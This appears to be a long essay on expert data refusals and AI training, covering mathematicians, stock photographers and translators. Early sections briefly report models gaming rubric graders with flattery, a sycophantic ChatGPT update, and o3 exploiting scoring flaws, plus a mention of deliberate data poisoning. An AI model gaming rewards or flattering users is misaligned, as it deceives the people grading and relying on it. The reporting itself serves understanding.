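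Experts still have to fix the grading flaws that a model learns to exploit. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, trained a model with a collection of more than 10,000 rubrics and raised its average score on open-ended tasks by 5.2 points. During training, the model learned to get higher grades by opening with flattery and praising its own answer, so the researchers wrote another rubric to penalize this. A developer that stops hearing from experts after the first draft of its rubrics may miss subtler tricks, such as a medical answer that mentions every warning on the list but buries the important one.

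### Signals from ordinary use

Users also supply feedback without being asked for it. The coding tool Cursor suggests a programmer's next few lines, and the programmer accepts or ignores them. Cursor's *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025) gives an example of how to turn this into a reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for staying silent. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

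0.75p − 0.25(1 − p)

which is positive only if p is above 25%. A model trained this way learns to keep quiet when it is unsure. Cursor's new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted 28% more of those it made. A programmer who refused paid work for an AI company but used Cursor at the office would still be helping to train it.

User feedback is a poor guide to quality when users can't judge it. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt before the launch that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the automated tests and user trials looked good.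 A patient is likely to give a thumbs-up to a reassuring answer whether or not it is right, so feedback from product use is a worse substitute for a doctor's judgement than for a programmer's.

### Automatic checking

A program can sometimes check an answer by comparing it with a known solution or by running code. Guo and colleagues used such checks to train a model called R1-Zero without any demonstrations of how to reason. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to more than 70%.

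The checker rewarded correct answers regardless of whether people could follow the reasoning, which was hard to read and sometimes switched between languages. To make the reasoning easier to read in the final version of R1, DeepSeek first trained the model on several thousand readable examples, some of which human annotators had cleaned up.

Software tests have a related weakness, because a model can pass a test without doing the task. The evaluator METR reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 exploited flaws in the scoring in about 30% of its attempts at one set of research engineering tasks. Programmers who write and repair tests therefore keep some leverage after those who write example solutions have lost theirs.

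Mathematics has the best automatic checkers. In Lean, a language for writing formal proofs, a small program verifies every logical step. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned mostly from this kind of verification. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model translated about a million problems in ordinary language into some 80 million formal ones, and AlphaProof practised by trying to prove or disprove them. Nobody had to grade these attempts, though people had written the original problems.

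### What mathematicians asked for in 2026

Mathematicians are few, they know one another, and many have secure jobs, so if a refusal by experts can work against automatic checking, it should work for them. In 2026 they also had a strong motive. Their first response was the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), a set of principles that Jarod Alper, Michael Barany and 14 colleagues wrote after a conference in the Netherlands. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it.

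The working group asks mathematicians to disclose their use of AI, take responsibility for every result they publish and credit the people whose ideas made it possible. It wants publishers to let authors opt out of having their work used to train AI, and professional societies to draft licences that protect them. It also asks governments for regulation and public computing facilities. Rodrigo Ochigame, an anthropologist in the group, told Scientific American (*Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*) that companies were using the work of mathematicians "who never intended to contribute to AI development".

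The declaration does not call for a boycott. It says individuals should "if necessary withdraw from harmful work" and enter only partnerships that respect its values, but each person decides when to withdraw. Some of its advice would even help developers. The group encourages open science and, where feasible, formal proofs, which make papers easier to review. Developers can train models on both, and the group notes that they use formal libraries this way.

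The declaration also gives the main reason a refusal would be difficult. Because a computer can check formal proofs, companies can generate and check huge numbers of problems, which provides "an effectively unlimited source of feedback". The companies hope the reasoning skills their models learn this way will carry over to other subjects. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (Gamburd, 2026) describes the proof checker as giving companies for free a verdict they must buy from human graders elsewhere. In the bargaining formula, c for this kind of feedback is close to the price of electricity and chips.

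### The call to refuse

Some mathematicians thought the declaration was too mild. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had settled a well-known question in group theory, one of ten results that together cost about $2,000 to produce. Chu, a doctoral student at the California Institute of Technology, responded in *Mathematicians need to act* by calling on colleagues to stop cooperating with AI companies. Chu asked them not to work for the companies, even unpaid, and specifically not to verify proofs for them. Chu also asked colleagues to refuse gifts, free subscriptions and research partnerships.

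Chu's argument depends on the claim that AI companies "need us", the mathematicians, to confirm results, improve write-ups and lend prestige. An untrained user who asks a chatbot for a breakthrough probably couldn't understand one. Another essay by Chu, *The AI dissenter viewpoint*, adds options including a boycott by the whole field and keeping new mathematics out of training data. It also mentions deliberately publishing faulty mathematics to damage models, a form of data poisoning that would also mislead human readers.

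*The crisis of AI-generated mathematics* (Weinreich, 2026) makes a similar case for total opposition. About 150 mathematicians wrote to Weinreich in the following six weeks, and the Association for Human Mathematics grew out of this correspondence. According to its *Members* page, anyone who joins promises not to provide AI companies with "technical labor, mathematical knowledge, consultation, or publicity". Members may also promise not to use AI in their research. By October 21, the association had 1,008 members, 654 of whom had made this second promise, according to Actu Alt Plus' *Pourquoi 1 008 mathématiciens refusent l'IA d'OpenAI* (2026).

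This organized refusal of expert feedback is almost exactly a data strike, and its pledge goes well beyond pay. It has familiar weaknesses, since members give up nothing by joining and the association can't enforce the promise. The 354 members who may still use AI in their research can supply useful signals whenever they correct a model's mistake. There is also a large pool of other people. According to Weinreich, about 8,000 had endorsed a separate statement of concern by late September. A developer that needed 50 of them would fall short only if about 7,950 refused.

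Developers can recruit top mathematicians too. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal (one of the highest honors in mathematics) in July 2026, announced a leave of absence to work on AI safety at OpenAI. Weinreich also criticizes First Proof, a project in which mathematicians test AI on research problems, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google funded it and some of the money went to its referees as research grants.

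Other mathematicians doubted that refusing was right or practical. *News, rumors, gossip*, Michael Harris's post on the blog Silicon Reckoner, describes a conference where some participants supported a moratorium, but all four colleagues at one lunch used commercial AI in their research. Harris is a number theorist who shares many of Chu's concerns. At least five younger participants reportedly wanted to shame anyone who joined an AI company, as unions shame strikebreakers. In the comments, a mathematician who seems to work at Google encouraged the activism but doubted that companies pursue mathematics as a marketing gimmick. He also said AI was catching many errors in his own papers, so people who abstained might be giving up something useful.

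Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, thinks the real product of mathematics is human understanding, and that theorems and proofs are only its residue. Mathematicians anxious about AI are therefore, in his view, worried about the wrong loss. This argument does little for their bargaining position, though it may comfort them, because a company can train a model on theorems and proofs without paying anyone to understand them.

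Chu accepts that people could use AI secretly, that other countries might not join, and that those who abstained could lose out to those who didn't. Chu still regards refusal as a moral duty, even if it fails, and hopes that arguing for it openly will help sympathetic colleagues find one another.

### The proofs of autumn 2026

Two proofs soon tested whether the companies needed mathematicians. On September 8, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. According to Gamburd, about ten thousand AI agents produced the proof in 88 hours. It filled 166 pages and 616,000 lines of Lean, and as far as Gamburd knew when he wrote, no one had read it in full. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with the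 company's model Claude, and it took 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day after several independent checks, as they report in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

For verification, Chu's claim no longer holds in its original form. Nobody could referee 17 million lines by hand, but automatic checking made that unnecessary. People still had to run the checks and vouch for the result, but a few volunteers were enough, so the absence of a thousand other mathematicians made no difference.

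The proofs did depend on mathematicians in two other ways. Gamburd notes that OpenAI's strategy came from a research program in which Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent years constructing similar solutions with pencil and paper. The proofs also relied on Lean's library, mathlib, in which hundreds of people have written more than 200,000 theorems and the definitions they use. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), Loeffler and Stoll describe how they added the theory of the function at the center of the Riemann hypothesis and a formal statement of the hypothesis.

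Definitions matter because a checker confirms only that a proof establishes the formal statement. In Lean, for example, the natural numbers start at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and 3 − 5 + 5 equals 5 rather than 3. Someone who carelessly translates a conjecture into Lean could therefore get a valid proof of the wrong statement. The Leiden working group warns about this gap between formal and human versions of a concept, and closing it still takes people who understand both.

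Neither dependence gives mathematicians much to withhold now. Mathlib's licence lets anyone reuse it, and its contributors can't revoke that permission. Refusing to contribute would therefore affect only future additions, which AI systems can increasingly write themselves. Published ideas are just as available. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) points out that AI systems can read anything a mathematician posts and that companies may train on it.

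Mathematicians could stop posting new ideas, and fear may lead them to do so even without a boycott. Chu describes having a proof strategy that another person would need three to six months to write up, but that a model might complete for about $200. Gamburd compares such secrecy to the sixteenth century, when mathematicians hid their methods from rivals. Keeping new ideas private would probably slow AI mathematics more than refusing to check proofs, but it would also deprive all other mathematicians of those ideas and could end the career of a young researcher without publications.

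### What the mathematicians obtained

Public criticism had more visible results than the refusal. Howlett, in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*, reported that 25 Fields Medalists published a statement on September 11 about a "severe misalignment" between the technology industry and their field. OpenAI responded by approaching some leading mathematicians, which led to a nine-member advisory group ten days later. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, emphasizes that its members are independent, unpaid and free to criticize. The economist Tyler Cowen (2026), in *The mathematicians rebel against AI*, objects that the medalists gave no argument for their belief that the people in control of AI will largely decide its effect on mathematics.

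The advisory group had little apparent influence at first. Its first advice was that leading AI companies should not test advanced mathematical problems on their internal models, according to the Association for Human Mathematics' *Statements* (2026). On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts about 372 problems, all from an internal model. It withdrew three of them for errors within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The association then urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI, which was meanwhile funding a program at the Simons Foundation, a major supporter of mathematical research.

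First Proof required access and transparency from any company that wanted to take part in its second round, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. Setting such conditions may be a better use of mathematicians' leverage than a general refusal, because a company can't produce a credible independent verdict on its own model. But a company doesn't need that verdict when it has a computer-checked proof of a famous conjecture.

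Refusal also works against mathematicians' own interest in clear proofs. Gamburd expects models to produce proofs too tangled for anyone to understand, because training rewards proofs that pass the checker and gives no credit for clarity. Mathematicians are the natural people to grade clarity, but if those who care most about it refuse to grade anything, training will rely on the checker alone.

### Fields without a checker

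Few professions have anything like Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. No program can verify that a contract protects a client or that a doctor has told a frightened patient the right amount. Programs can check some parts of this work, such as a drug dose or a citation to a court case, but a model can get all of those right and still give bad advice.

Epoch AI's test shows how much automatic measures can miss. Epoch graded the six models by hand against the standard it expects of its employees, and none met it on any task. In research, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, a gap that only graders who knew the work could see, since the two are roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level on one task, analyzing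 a data center, so the need for such graders may shrink.

Developers' spending suggests that they know this. Recruiters offered civil rights attorneys $400 an hour during the wave of AI proofs, which they would be unlikely to do if AI graders could do the same job for a few cents.

### How replaceable a profession's feedback is

Suppose a developer needs grades for 100,000 medical answers a year, and a doctor takes ten minutes over each. That is 16,667 hours of work. If doctors instead spend an hour on each of 1,000 rubrics, and a model does the grading, the doctors need only check a sample. Checking 1,000 of the grades would take another 167 hours. These invented figures give the following totals:

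| Hours of expert work | First year | Later years, if 10% of rubrics go out of date | Later years, if 50% go out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors grade every answer | 16,667 | 16,667 | 16,667 |
| Doctors write rubrics and check a sample | 1,167 | 267 | 667 |

In a field that changes slowly, a refusal in the second year would withhold 267 hours of work. One doctor could do that in seven weeks, so the developer would need only one who was willing to break the refusal. In a fast-changing field it would need two or three, who are still easy to find in cardiology but may be impossible to find in a rare disease. How quickly knowledge goes out of date therefore matters mostly in small specialties.

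The remaining hours influence direction most, because experts spend them deciding what counts as a good answer. A doctor who writes rubrics has more say over a chatbot than one who grades a thousand answers, but she is also more vulnerable, because a developer that dislikes her criteria can replace her cheaply. She is safest if few others could write the criteria and the developer would notice that a replacement's were worse. Mathematicians at the frontier of a subject are as scarce as any specialists, but Lean has made their scarcity almost irrelevant to checking whether a proof is correct.

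## Stock photographers who withdrew their pictures

Stock photographers are much easier to replace than research mathematicians or specialists in a rare disease. They sell through agencies, which are websites that license ready-made pictures to advertisers and publishers, and earn a small royalty for each download. More than a million people supply the largest agencies, which now also sell their archives to AI developers as training data. In the summer of 2020, before image generators were widely known, photographers pulled back from two of these sites, Shutterstock and Unsplash, but organized only at Shutterstock.

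### The Shutterstock withdrawal

The Shutterstock dispute was about pay, not AI. On May 26, 2020, the company announced that, starting June 1, a contributor's royalty rate would depend on sales in the current calendar year instead of lifetime earnings. Everyone would go back to the lowest level each January. According to *Shutterstock contributors unite to form coalition*, an article on the Australian photography site Inside Imaging, contributors who had typically earned 25 to 38 cents per download now reported payments of 10 cents.

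Within weeks, more than 4,000 people had joined a Facebook group called the Stock Coalition. It asked contributors to disable their portfolios between June 15 and June 30, the day Shutterstock would measure its collection for its quarterly report to investors. One contributor, Merab Shonia, tracked the size of the archive by running a blank search. It returned 326 million files on June 1 and 318 million on June 18, a drop of 2.5%. Contributors probably withdrew more files than this drop shows, because Shutterstock said it was adding 1.8 million a week.

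Shutterstock didn't change the pay scale, but some coalition members reported one-off royalties of $3.90 after they disabled their pictures, which Inside Imaging took as an attempt to lure them back. If so, Shutterstock was paying a few valued contributors more and leaving everyone else's rate alone, which is easy for a buyer with many suppliers to do.

The company's figures for the quarter offer little evidence that the coalition's campaign had an effect. Shutterstock (2020) reported about 340 million images, 21% more than a year earlier, which is hard to reconcile with Shonia's 318 million files. The company doesn't explain the difference, but it may have counted pictures that their owners had disabled. Revenue fell by 2% and paid downloads by 6%, but the campaign covered only the last two weeks of the quarter, and the pandemic had already cut customers' marketing budgets.

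Shutterstock's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2020, allows a comparison over a longer period:

| | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images at the end of the year | 242 million | 314 million | 360 million |
| Increase during the year | 72 million | 72 million | 46 million |
| Paid downloads | 179.6 million | 187.8 million | 180.0 million |
| Revenue | $623 million | $651 million | $667 million |
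| Cost of revenue, as a share of revenue | 43% | 43% | 39% |

The withdrawal may have slowed the collection's growth, which was a third lower in 2020 than in 2019. Growth was slower in the second half of 2020 than in the first, so some contributors may have stopped uploading permanently. The pandemic, which kept many photographers at home, is another possible reason for the slowdown.

Revenue still rose by 2%. Profit more than tripled, mostly because the company spent less on marketing, royalties and product development. Shutterstock attributes the lower royalties partly to the drop in downloads and partly to "a modification in the way we compensate contributors".

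The action failed because the coalition wanted Shutterstock to reverse the pay cut and it did not. A later article in Inside Imaging follows Shutterstock's financial accounts into 2022, when pay levels were still resetting every January. By the first quarter of that year, cost of revenue, which consists largely of royalties but also includes hosting and card fees, had fallen from 43% of revenue to 35%. At the earlier percentage, the company would have spent roughly $15 million more that quarter.

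### Why the company could wait

Shutterstock had about 1.6 million approved contributors at the end of 2020, so about one in 400 belonged to the coalition. The company could replace eight million files in less than five weeks at the upload rate it claimed.

Shutterstock also had far more pictures than it needed. Customers made 180 million paid downloads in 2020 from a collection of 360 million images, so the average picture sold about once every two years. Losing 2.5% of them would matter only if customers couldn't find close substitutes for the missing pictures. The coalition's spokesperson, Dimitar Gorgev, argued that the people leaving were the high-quality producers buyers came for. But even Shutterstock's five highest earners together accounted for less than 5% of downloads, so losing a few top contributors could not have hurt it much.

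Free riders usually just avoid the sacrifices of a strike, but here they could profit from it. If one photographer withdraws a picture of a handshake, a designer who needs one will license someone else's. That sale pays a royalty to a contributor who stayed and, under the new pay scale, moves them closer to the next pay level.

The pay cut left some contributors with less income to lose by refusing. One commented below Inside Imaging's article that a monthly income of $800 had fallen to about $100, so leaving would cost only that $100. Contributors could also move their pictures to a competitor, because Shutterstock rarely demanded exclusive rights. Dreamstime, a rival agency, had recently raised its royalty rate by 10% and said it was attracting new contributors quickly, though that growth had begun in January, before the dispute.

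Moving to a rival resembles conscious data contribution. It works only if customers follow, and in 2020 Shutterstock's number of subscribers grew by 45%.

### Unsplash opens its pictures to AI developers

Unlike Shutterstock, Unsplash lets anyone use most of its pictures for free, even commercially. In August 2020 it released a dataset describing 25,000 of them, with keywords, colors and other details, and allowed companies to train AI on it. Photographers received no payment and could not opt out, though they could delete their pictures or their accounts.

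In *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data*, Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues (2024) treated the release as a natural experiment, in which chance sorts people into groups much as a researcher would. Unsplash had chosen the pictures with a database query. A picture qualified if Unsplash's editors had selected it as one of the site's better pictures and image-recognition software was more than 90% confident that it showed nature. The query took 25,000 qualifying pictures in no specified order, so the selection depended largely on how the database stored them.

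The dataset included work by 8,298 photographers. The researchers compared them with 3,754 others who had qualifying pictures but none in the dataset. They measured how each group's uploads changed after the dataset was created and took the difference between the two changes as the effect of being included.

Photographers in the dataset had been uploading an average of 2.9 pictures a month. Their uploads fell by 1.1 pictures a month, or 38%, relative to the comparison group. The researchers round this to about 40% for those who stayed on the site. By May 2023, about 4.5% of their accounts were gone from the site, compared with 3.8% in the comparison group, but chance could plausibly explain this small difference.

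The photographers' existing pictures were slightly less likely to disappear than the comparison group's, so the photographers mostly withheld new work and left their old work up. Deleting it would have done little, since Unsplash had already published the dataset and its licence lets people keep using a picture after the photographer removes it.

Professionals seem to have reacted most. Photographers whose earlier pictures suggested they used professional equipment cut their uploads by about 1.2 a month, compared with 0.7 for the rest. Those who advertised on their profiles that they were for hire cut theirs by 1.6. The overall decline grew from 34% to 49% after August 2022, when the release of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that people could run on a home computer, made it obvious what such training data was for.

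### Less varied and less novel pictures

The researchers also asked whether the new pictures added anything to Unsplash's collection. They converted each picture's keywords into a list of numbers, so that pictures with related keywords had similar lists, and compared new uploads with those from before June 2019. On average, new pictures from photographers in the dataset were about 5% more similar to the old ones than they would otherwise have been, and had about 28% more close matches in the old collection.

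The pictures became duller overall mainly because photographers who took more unusual ones were contributing a smaller share of the uploads. When the researchers compared each person's uploads before and after the release, most of the change disappeared, so individual photographers hadn't started taking duller pictures.

The learning curve applies to random losses of data, but the loss at Unsplash was not random. Uploads of pictures that the editors had selected fell by about 60%, much more than uploads in general. A developer who only counted new files would have underestimated the loss.

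### What opening the whole catalogue might have done

The dataset included only about 4% of Unsplash's contributors, and the researchers estimate that its release reduced the flow of new pictures to the site by 2% over three years. They then calculated what would have happened if Unsplash had opened its whole catalogue to commercial AI use and everyone had reacted like the photographers in the dataset. The number of pictures per user would have grown by 31% instead of 51%, which reduces the flow by

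1 − 0.31 / 0.51 = 39%

Even that would have been a modest loss for a developer who kept the old pictures. Unsplash grew from 1.9 million pictures in June 2020 to 5.0 million in May 2023. With 39% fewer additions, it would have had about 3.8 million, 24% fewer than it actually had. On a learning curve with an exponent of 0.3, a model trained on the smaller collection would have about 8.5% more reducible error. The gap would widen each year, though, and the curve doesn't account for the loss of the more unusual pictures.

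The estimate also assumes that people react the same way whether a site singles them out or includes everyone. They might react less if nobody else were spared, or more if the news spread further.

### A refusal without a demand

No group called for the response at Unsplash, and the photographers did not coordinate or make a joint demand, so it was not a data strike. They did not face Olson's free-rider problem, because each person who uploaded less was doing what he or she preferred. They also avoided the legal risk of a joint refusal.

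But Unsplash had nobody to negotiate with. In October 2022 it launched a paid service, Unsplash+, which offers contributors money and forbids using their pictures to train AI. Photographers in the dataset were three times as likely as the comparison group to contribute to Unsplash+. An organized group might have demanded those terms, but Peukert and colleagues don't show that Unsplash offered them because uploads fell.

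Unsplash contributors also worked for exposure, so those who uploaded less gave up no income. A doctor who earns $150 an hour for grading answers would lose pay by withholding them, so she would probably react less strongly to news she disliked.

### How far to trust the 40%

The main weakness of the study is that the two groups were not equally active. Photographers in the dataset had been uploading about three pictures a month and the comparison group about one, presumably because people with many qualifying pictures were more likely to have one chosen. Suppose the dataset had no effect, but everyone lost interest over time and uploaded half as much. The first group would fall from 3.0 to 1.5 pictures a month and the second from 1.0 to 0.5. The study's method would then give a difference of one picture a month, which is close to the study's actual result.

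A model that compares percentage changes avoids this problem. Peukert and colleagues report one in an appendix, and it shows no significant effect for the full sample. When they leave out the most active 5% or 10% of photographers, it shows a decline of 16% or 18%. They prefer their main method because the percentage model is sensitive to a few very active users and its estimates are harder to interpret. Uploads were steady in both groups for 18 months before the release, which is some evidence against a general loss of interest. Still, the real effect on a typical photographer may be closer to 20% than to 40%.

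The photographers' motives are also uncertain. Esade's *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on*, a summary from the business school where one of the researchers works, notes that the photographers were not asked for their reasons. Unsplash announced the dataset in its newsletter, which some photographers may have missed. The study also counts from June 25, when Unsplash compiled the dataset. Unsplash did not announce it until August 6, so photographers had nothing to react to in the first six weeks.

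Other evidence suggests that the photographers knew about the dataset. Those with several pictures in it reduced their uploads by 45%, compared with 22% for those with one, although the first group had also been more active. About a thousand of the photographers had Instagram accounts that the researchers could track, and their posting there didn't change, so they had apparently lost enthusiasm for Unsplash rather than for photography.

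### What agencies pay for training

Agencies have since turned their archives into training data, and some now also sell expert feedback. Shutterstock (2026) names OpenAI and the image and video companies Black Forest Labs and Runway among the businesses it supports. It offers them pictures, "expert creative feedback" and preference data on what looks good. Daniel Mandell, who runs this business, says a continuous flow of fresh data is now as essential as computing power. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but if he is right, the people who supply that data have more leverage than they did in 2020.

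Shutterstock set up a Contributor Fund in 2022 that pays contributors a share of the revenue from these deals in proportion to how much of their work is in the datasets. Contributors can opt out of future datasets, but they can't withdraw their work from data that a developer has already bought. Opting out together would cost photographers less than the 2020 refusal did, because they could withhold their pictures from AI training while continuing to sell them to ordinary customers.

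Adobe trains its image generator, Firefly, on pictures from its agency, Adobe Stock, and Adobe (2026) confirms that contributors can't opt out. Photographers who object have to stop selling there and lose all their income from the site.

Adobe pays contributors an annual Firefly bonus, and paid the fourth on September 17, 2026. The amount depends on how much of a contributor's work Adobe considered for training in the preceding twelve months and how many licences that work sold. A rare picture that adds something new to the training data but seldom sells may therefore earn little.

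Adobe doesn't publish the bonus amounts. For three months, it lowered the minimum withdrawal from $25 to $1 for people who received the bonus, which suggests that many of the payments are small. Adobe maintains that its terms already allow the training and that the bonus is at its discretion. Contributors have no agreed price they can hold Adobe to, and Adobe can stop paying at any time.

### Machine-made pictures in the archive

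Part of the bonus goes to people who upload AI-generated pictures, because Adobe Stock accepts them and Adobe considers them for training. According to PetaPixel's *Almost Half of the Images on Adobe Stock Are AI-Generated* (2025), the photographer Robert Kneschke counted 8.5 million such pictures in May 2023 and 313 million in April 2025, alongside 342 million photographs. Adobe disputes the resulting 48% share but gave no alternative figure in its statement. Shutterstock and Getty Images, another large agency, barred contributors from uploading AI-generated pictures in 2022.

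In early 2025 Adobe Stock was accepting more than 29 million machine-made pictures a month, by Kneschke's count. At that rate it could replace eight million withdrawn files in little more than a week. Many customers who want a generic sunset or handshake won't mind if the picture is machine-made. Machine-made pictures are a weaker substitute for training, as is model-written text, and Adobe seems to have more of them than it wants. In May 2025 Adobe introduced upload limits based on contributors' past sales and acceptance rates, after many photographers complained that it was rejecting their work as too similar to what it already had.

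### Getty Images v. Stability AI

Photographers' leverage over training also depends on whether developers need permission to use their pictures. Getty Images, which bought Unsplash in 2021, sued the maker of Stable Diffusion in London in 2023 for copying millions of its pictures. During the trial, Getty dropped its main claim about training because it couldn't show that the training had taken place in Britain. In November 2025 the High Court rejected the remaining copyright claim, holding that a model that doesn't store the pictures is not an infringing copy of them. Getty won only a narrow trademark claim about early versions that reproduced its watermarks. It obtained permission to appeal the copyright ruling and has a separate lawsuit in California.

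The judgment makes it harder to use British copyright law against a model trained outside Britain, but it didn't decide whether training in Britain on copyrighted pictures is legal. If developers can legally copy any picture they find online, a photographer who opts out of a paid dataset loses the fee, and their pictures may end up in the training data anyway.

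## Translators who refuse to correct machine output

Unlike photographers, who had finished their pictures before agencies turned them into training data, translators produce training data as they work. They have done so since the early 1990s, when they began using translation memories, which are databases that store each sentence of a text beside its translation. When a similar sentence comes up in a later job, the software suggests the stored translation, and the translator accepts or adapts it. Latin American Literature Today's *Are Translators Necessary?* (2025) says the developers of these tools promised translators that the software would only assist them.

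Moorkens and Lewis (2019), in *Research Questions and a Proposal for the Future Governance of Translation Data*, describe how translation memory made its early users more productive, until clients began to demand discounts for sentences that resembled stored ones. At €0.09 a word, a translator would once have earned €900 for a 10,000-word manual. If the memory already covers 45% of the text and the client pays nothing for that part, the fee falls to €495, though the translator usually still has to read the whole manual and make it consistent. The rate and the 45% are examples from *The Art of Translation reduced to Data*, an essay by the Irish-language translator Tadhg Mac Eoghain.

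Translators normally hand over the translation memory with the finished job, even if the contract doesn't mention it. Moorkens and Lewis found that its legal ownership was often unclear and, as far as they knew, untested in court. Agencies typically remove translators' names from the files before passing them on. Translators had mostly tolerated this sharing because they benefited from others' stored work in the same field. They were less happy about clients using the memories to train translation software, which could then compete with them in any field.

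### How translations become training data

An engineer can use a translation memory as a ready-made collection of demonstrations, with the original sentence as the prompt and the translation as the answer to imitate. Moorkens and Lewis mention one company that held more than 8.7 billion pairs of sentences or phrases in over 222 languages.

In *Translators as Invisible Teachers of AI*, Yamada (2026) traces how this material reaches AI developers. Translation agencies acquire translation memories by contract, and some large agencies train their own software on them or sell them. Developers also copy translated government documents and subtitles from the web. Translation research produced the Transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, but Yamada cautions that chatbots learn mainly from ordinary text in one language.

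Post-editing, in which a translator corrects a machine's draft, keeps supplying developers with expert feedback. In an account published by LeadingAge Ohio, the German translator Julian Pintat was correcting an oil rig manual in which the machine had translated "scale", meaning a mineral deposit, as a musical scale and as a weighing device. Each time a translator fixes such a mistake, the file records both the error and the correction. That pair is more useful for training than another correct sentence about oil rigs, because it shows the developer where the software fails.

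Refusing to post-edit cuts off only this last source. Yamada therefore recommends a different response to each source: union-style organizing against agencies, rules for the platforms that pool the data, and copyright reform for translations on the web.

### Copyright and "appropriation without consumption"

Copyright gives most commercial translators little control over training. A translator can hold copyright in the wording of a translation, but contracts usually transfer it to the client, who can then object. Copyright doesn't cover a translator's style or habits of judgement, which Yamada thinks are the most valuable things a model learns.

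Japan is especially permissive. Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act lets people use a work for purposes such as data analysis, provided they are not using it to enjoy "the thoughts or sentiments" it expresses. They may use only as much as the purpose requires and must not unreasonably harm the copyright holder's interests. A developer can therefore generally train a model on a translated novel without the permission a publisher would need to sell copies, because nobody reads the novel during training. Yamada calls this "appropriation without consumption".

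The exception for unreasonable harm might help a translator whose style a model imitates. But the translator would have to own the rights to particular translations and prove that the developer had used them.

The European Union lets rights holders bar commercial data mining by posting a machine-readable notice, and it requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. American courts decide case by case whether training is fair use. A translator in Paris who has signed away the copyright must rely on the client to post the notice, so the EU rules give Parisian translators less of an advantage over those in Tokyo than they seem to.

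Yamada argues that translators still have some leverage "in principle", because model collapse makes fresh human work more valuable and professional translations are unusually clean data. But translators have no institution through which to bargain. Agencies have also kept their old human translations, so model collapse is little threat to them.

### Individual refusals and boycott calls

Mac Eoghain was translating from German into Irish for a large agency when it announced that all further work for one client would be post-editing at half the rate. He replied that he did not do post-editing. The next day he saw several advertisements for German-to-Irish translators, and when he wrote the essay he did not yet know whether the agency had found a translator.

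He now tells every agency that he refuses post-editing on principle. He also skips most of the unpaid tasks that agencies expect, such as updating lists of terms and evaluating other people's translations, and sometimes doesn't return the translation memory. But because he has bills to pay, he still translates documents for European Union institutions, which share the translations with one another and use them to improve their software.

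He earns the rest of his income through Guerrilla Media Collective, a cooperative whose members refuse to use translation software. A translator and an editor work on each text together, and sympathetic clients pay extra for it. This protects the members' way of working, but it puts no pressure on a developer that was not expecting their data.

The clearest call for a boycott came from ATAA, the French subtitlers' association, which has 550 members. In *Machine-translated subtitling* (2022), it responded to reports that a streaming platform's subcontractors were using machine translation by telling translators offered correction work to "Reject these jobs systematically!" After meeting the association, the platform's representatives said they also opposed machine-translated subtitles. The association removed the platform's name from its statement but added that the job offers had not changed.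 Because subcontractors handled the work, the platform's opposition was not enough to stop the offers.

The equivalent Spanish association, ATRAE, protested after learning that the Spanish subtitles of the Netflix series *Squid Game* were post-edited machine output. It urged the platforms to abandon the practice and asked viewers to complain through their Netflix accounts, but it did not ask its members to turn down the work.

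AVTE, the European federation of subtitlers, has seemed less certain. Its *Sustainable Future in the World of Machine Translation* argues that well-organized post-editing could improve translators' poor working conditions. In a later statement, AVTE (2024) calls post-editing "more of a hindrance than a help". The federation also says it objects only to "the theft of human work" and unethical uses of AI, not to technology that helps translators.

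### What the professional associations ask for

Literary translators' associations have mostly asked for consent and payment. CEATL, a European council of 34 associations that speaks for about 10,000 literary translators, issued a statement in November 2023, according to Slator, a translation industry news service. CEATL wants authors to negotiate any use of their work for AI training as an opt-in clause, AI companies to be open about their data, and no public money to go to AI publishing. A publisher could meet all of these demands and still hire people to correct machine translations.

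In Britain, the Society of Authors, which represents writers and translators, has focused on the law. The Freelance's *ʻNo means no’* (2026) lists the society among five organizations behind a January 2026 report on AI and creators' rights. The MP who hosted a meeting in Parliament that June said campaigners were "not getting very far" in securing firm commitments to legislate.

Commercial translators have had less guidance. IA-lerte générale, a French collective of non-literary translators, complains in *Whistleblowing on AI* that official professional bodies have taken no clear position. These bodies presumably include the Société française des traducteurs (SFT), the main French association for such translators.

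The French collective En chair et en os ("In the flesh") has come closest to a mass refusal. *Tenir closes les portes de la bergerie* (Rolland, 2023) describes the collective's appeal, which appeared in the newspaper *Libération* with the support of prominent writers and filmmakers. According to Mac Eoghain, the collective wants a mass boycott of machine translation and has nearly 7,000 signatures on its manifesto. Many signatories may never have been offered post-editing work, so the number of signatures is a poor measure of how many jobs went unfilled.

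### Harlequin changes its translators

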